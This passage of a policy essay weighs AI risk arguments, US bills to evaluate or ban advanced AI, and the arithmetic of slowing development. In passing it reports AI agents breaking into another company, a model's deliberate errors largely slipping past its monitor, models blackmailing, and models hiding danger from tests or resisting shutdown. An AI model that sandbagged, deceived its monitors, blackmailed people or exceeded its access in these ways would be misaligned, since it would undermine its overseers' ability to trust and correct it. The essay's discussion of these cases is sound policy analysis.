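Waiting also assumes that the evidence will arrive in time. That is reasonable for misuse, since criminals will try out a model as soon as they get access. The assumption is less safe for misalignment, because a model that recognises tests may show no sign of danger until it is too capable to correct. Ball wrote that he wouldn't necessarily be shocked if evidence of danger came soon, and that radically more capable models might call for new kinds of regulation. By that standard, the case for waiting is weaker now than in 2024.

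### Resilience instead of control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, agree that checks in advance suit AI badly, because risks are hard to discover before deployment, but they start from premises opposite to MIRI's. In *AI as normal technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and expect people and organisations to remain in control of AI far more advanced than today's.

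"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI changes the world through deployment, and that organisations deploy it slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. A system has to do well in unimportant jobs before anyone gives it important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or broke traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. The paper treats deception by models as an engineering problem, and argues that defenders have the advantage because they can examine the inside of a model and surround it with several layers of protection.

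They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. They also reject cost-benefit calculations like the one above, because there is no record of similar past events and no precise model from which to derive m, so estimates vary enormously. In their view, a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

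Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit harm and recover from it. They divide the measures into four groups. Three of them should help whatever AI turns out to be:

- strengthening society in general, for example by protecting the free press;
- building knowledge and capacity, through transparency rules, research and technical experts in government;
- preparing for specific dangers, through early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

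The fourth group includes promoting competition, encouraging open models and having several regulators instead of one. They concede that these measures might make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously.

Disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which are also in the frontier bills, appeal both to people who expect superintelligence soon and to people who consider the idea confused. The two groups disagree about licences and bans. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose these, arguing that they concentrate AI in a few companies and create single points of failure.

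The July attack tests several of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. They expected agents trained to pursue one objective over a long time to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous". OpenAI's agents were both ineffective and dangerous, since they broke into another company and gained nothing by it. The attack also happened before any deployment, which counts against the view that risks arise mainly from deployment. But Hugging Face itself noticed the intrusion, so ordinary security provided some of the protection they would expect.

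Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about gradual trust works when failures in small jobs predict failures in large ones. They don't in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the mock dictator, because he knows that people are watching. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better AI will also improve the detection of deception. OpenAI's monitor mostly missed the deliberate errors of its model Astra, which is evidence against this so far. But that evidence comes from one model and one method, and their prediction was about decades.

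### Requiring evidence before a verdict

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the government collect the missing evidence itself. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with some of the testing done in secret. Developers of these models would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and weights. Releasing a model without complying would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day.

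The programme would estimate how likely each model is to scheme or escape control, but the bill doesn't require any particular result for release. A developer whose model schemed in every test could release it the next day if the developer had supplied the required information. The bill therefore allows release without proof of safety, as a disclosure law would, but the government learns far more than it would from a published report.

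The bill's effect on smarter-than-human AI would come later. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight and then update it every year. The plan would cover licences and monitoring of AI hardware. The department would also have to propose options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

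According to the MIRI analysis, the bill would be useful mostly as preparation. The government would gain technical skill and a precedent for imposing burdens on AI development when necessary, and the United States would have more credibility in negotiations with other countries. The author wanted the plan to explain how the government would make sure that nobody was building superintelligence abroad.

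The gap the author saw over training may be slightly narrower than it seems. The text counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, so the department could arguably ask for information at that point. But the ban applies only to providing a model to people outside the company, so a company that kept its most capable model to itself would never need the government's permission.

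### Banning superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) would change what happens when nobody can prove a system is safe. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. According to The Standard, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual threshold in the frontier bills. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release one that wasn't already on the market, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. People who recklessly broke some of the provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

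After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is close to the rule for medicines. The department would still have to decide what counts as enough evidence, but without it the system would stay off the market.

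The ban depends on how superintelligence is defined, and its sponsors have already changed the definition once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary of the planned bill, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Three weeks later, the definition covered AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The earlier version could arguably have covered some existing models.

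Regulators would need capability evaluations to enforce either definition. Because these evaluations give only a lower bound on what a system can do, they could show that it had crossed the threshold but not that it hadn't. The pause avoids this problem because a company can calculate how many operations a training run will use before starting it.

To catch systems earlier, the bill also forbids "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds the ability to speed up AI research and to keep running when somebody tries to shut the system down. These characteristics are easier to test for than superintelligence. But many current models can deceive people,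 so the department would have to set a threshold for deception or ban nearly every model.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's safety staff. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Passing the bill will be difficult even after the November elections. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Wiblin thinks winning that many Republican votes would take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack.

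### What slowing down would achieve

In September, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace rather than a ban. WLRN reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, agreed with him. Wiblin wants Congress to slow the race at least while models are near human level, so that companies have time to test their models, check the work those models do, and improve their alignment methods. He thinks it more likely than not that, without that time, people will build misaligned superintelligence that can hide its misalignment, and that this or another mistake will lead to disaster.

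In the headroom illustration, capability doubles every 4 months and the assurance level doubles every 12, so headroom runs out after 6 months. If a slowdown halves the pace of AI, so that capability doubles every 8 months, headroom shrinks by 1/8 − 1/12 = 1/24 of a doubling each month and lasts 24 months, four times as long.

| Case | Headroom gone after | Capability at that point (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
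| No slowdown | 6 months | 2.8 |
| Capability doubles every 8 months | 24 months | 8 |
| Complete pause for 12 months, then full speed | 24 months | 8 |
| Capability doubles every 8 months, and alignment research also slows by half | 12 months | 2.8 |

Slowing down postpones the date and also gives alignment research longer to advance. After 24 months, the methods work on systems 8 times as capable as today's, compared with 2.8 times without a slowdown. A complete pause for a year gives the same result as half speed for two years.

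As the last row of the table shows, if alignment research slows as much as capability research, the methods fail at the same level of capability as before, only later. This could easily happen, since researchers often need the newest models to study the newest faults. Anthropic, for example, got its models to stop blackmailing by training them on new material. During the Sanders–Casar pause, as The Standard describes it, nobody could fine-tune a covered system, so researchers would have to try such fixes on smaller models unless the bill exempted them. A company also couldn't use training to fix a fault it found in a model already on the market. A pause would help alignment research more if it let companies make models safer but not more capable, though the two are hard to separate.

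Slowing down may also not be enough. Suppose existing methods are already one doubling short of what today's systems need. At half speed the shortfall would keep growing, because capability would still double faster than the assurance level. Only a pause, or a slowdown to less than the pace of alignment research, would close the gap, and a pause would take 12 months to do so. This explains much of the disagreement between Amodei, who wants companies to pace themselves, and MIRI, which wants them to stop.

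Nobody has yet shown that agreement among executives can produce a slowdown. METR was still finding signs of faster progress at Anthropic in the weeks after Amodei's essay. Casar objected that voluntary promises based on each company's risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry".

### Enforcement, rivals and lost benefits

Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest objection to a ban is that governments couldn't enforce it. Many organisations have published their code, data and training methods, and a wealthy state could easily afford even the best models. Better algorithms and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost. If developers needed half as much computing each year for the same result, a fixed limit of 10²⁵ operations would, after three years, allow models that originally needed 8 × 10²⁵. The Sanders–Casar bill lets the department adjust the limit every year, but officials would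 have to keep track of how much more efficient training had become.

Rule-breakers would still need large numbers of advanced chips to train the most capable models. MIRI's proposal to track AI hardware relies on this, so it would work better now, while training needs vast data centres, than later. Enforcement may therefore become harder as the evidence of danger grows.

A slowdown in one country also helps its rivals. Suppose a rival is one doubling, or 4 months, behind the leader, and only the leader slows to doubling every 8 months. The rival catches up after 8 months. If it can use the leader's safety methods, its headroom runs out after 12 months. The leader's slowdown then adds at most 6 months instead of 18. In practice it might add more, because rivals often learn from the leader's models, or less, if the rival ignores the safety methods.

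Trump opposes a slowdown for this reason. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, adding that the United States was well ahead of China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would have the new department and the State Department seek such an agreement. Sanders compared it to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Inspectors could count missiles, but an agreement on AI would need an equally reliable way to count chips or training runs.

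In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace responds to the belief that slowing AI is impossible. She concedes that the difficulties are substantial, but observes that people who work on alignment take on enormous technical obstacles with enthusiasm and then dismiss political ones without much thought. That criticism is fair, though it doesn't show that a slowdown would succeed.

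A slowdown may also lead to a jump in capability when it ends, if companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms in the meantime. In the illustration, a year's pause raises the assurance level from 2 to 4. If capability then jumped to 8, where it would have been without the pause, the assurance level would be only half what was needed. An agreement that limited chips as well as training would reduce this danger.

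The remaining drawback is the loss of whatever good the delayed systems would have done. Casar said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, and people could keep using models already on the market. But a pause would hold back better models for medical research along with the dangerous ones, and some patients would wait longer for treatments. If a year's delay does harm D and a catastrophe would do harm L, the delay is worthwhile on average when it reduces the probability of a catastrophe by more than D/L. If L is 1,000 times D, a reduction of more than 0.1 percentage points would be enough. People who expect AI to remain under control think a delay would reduce the risk by almost nothing, so they consider nearly any lost benefit too much.
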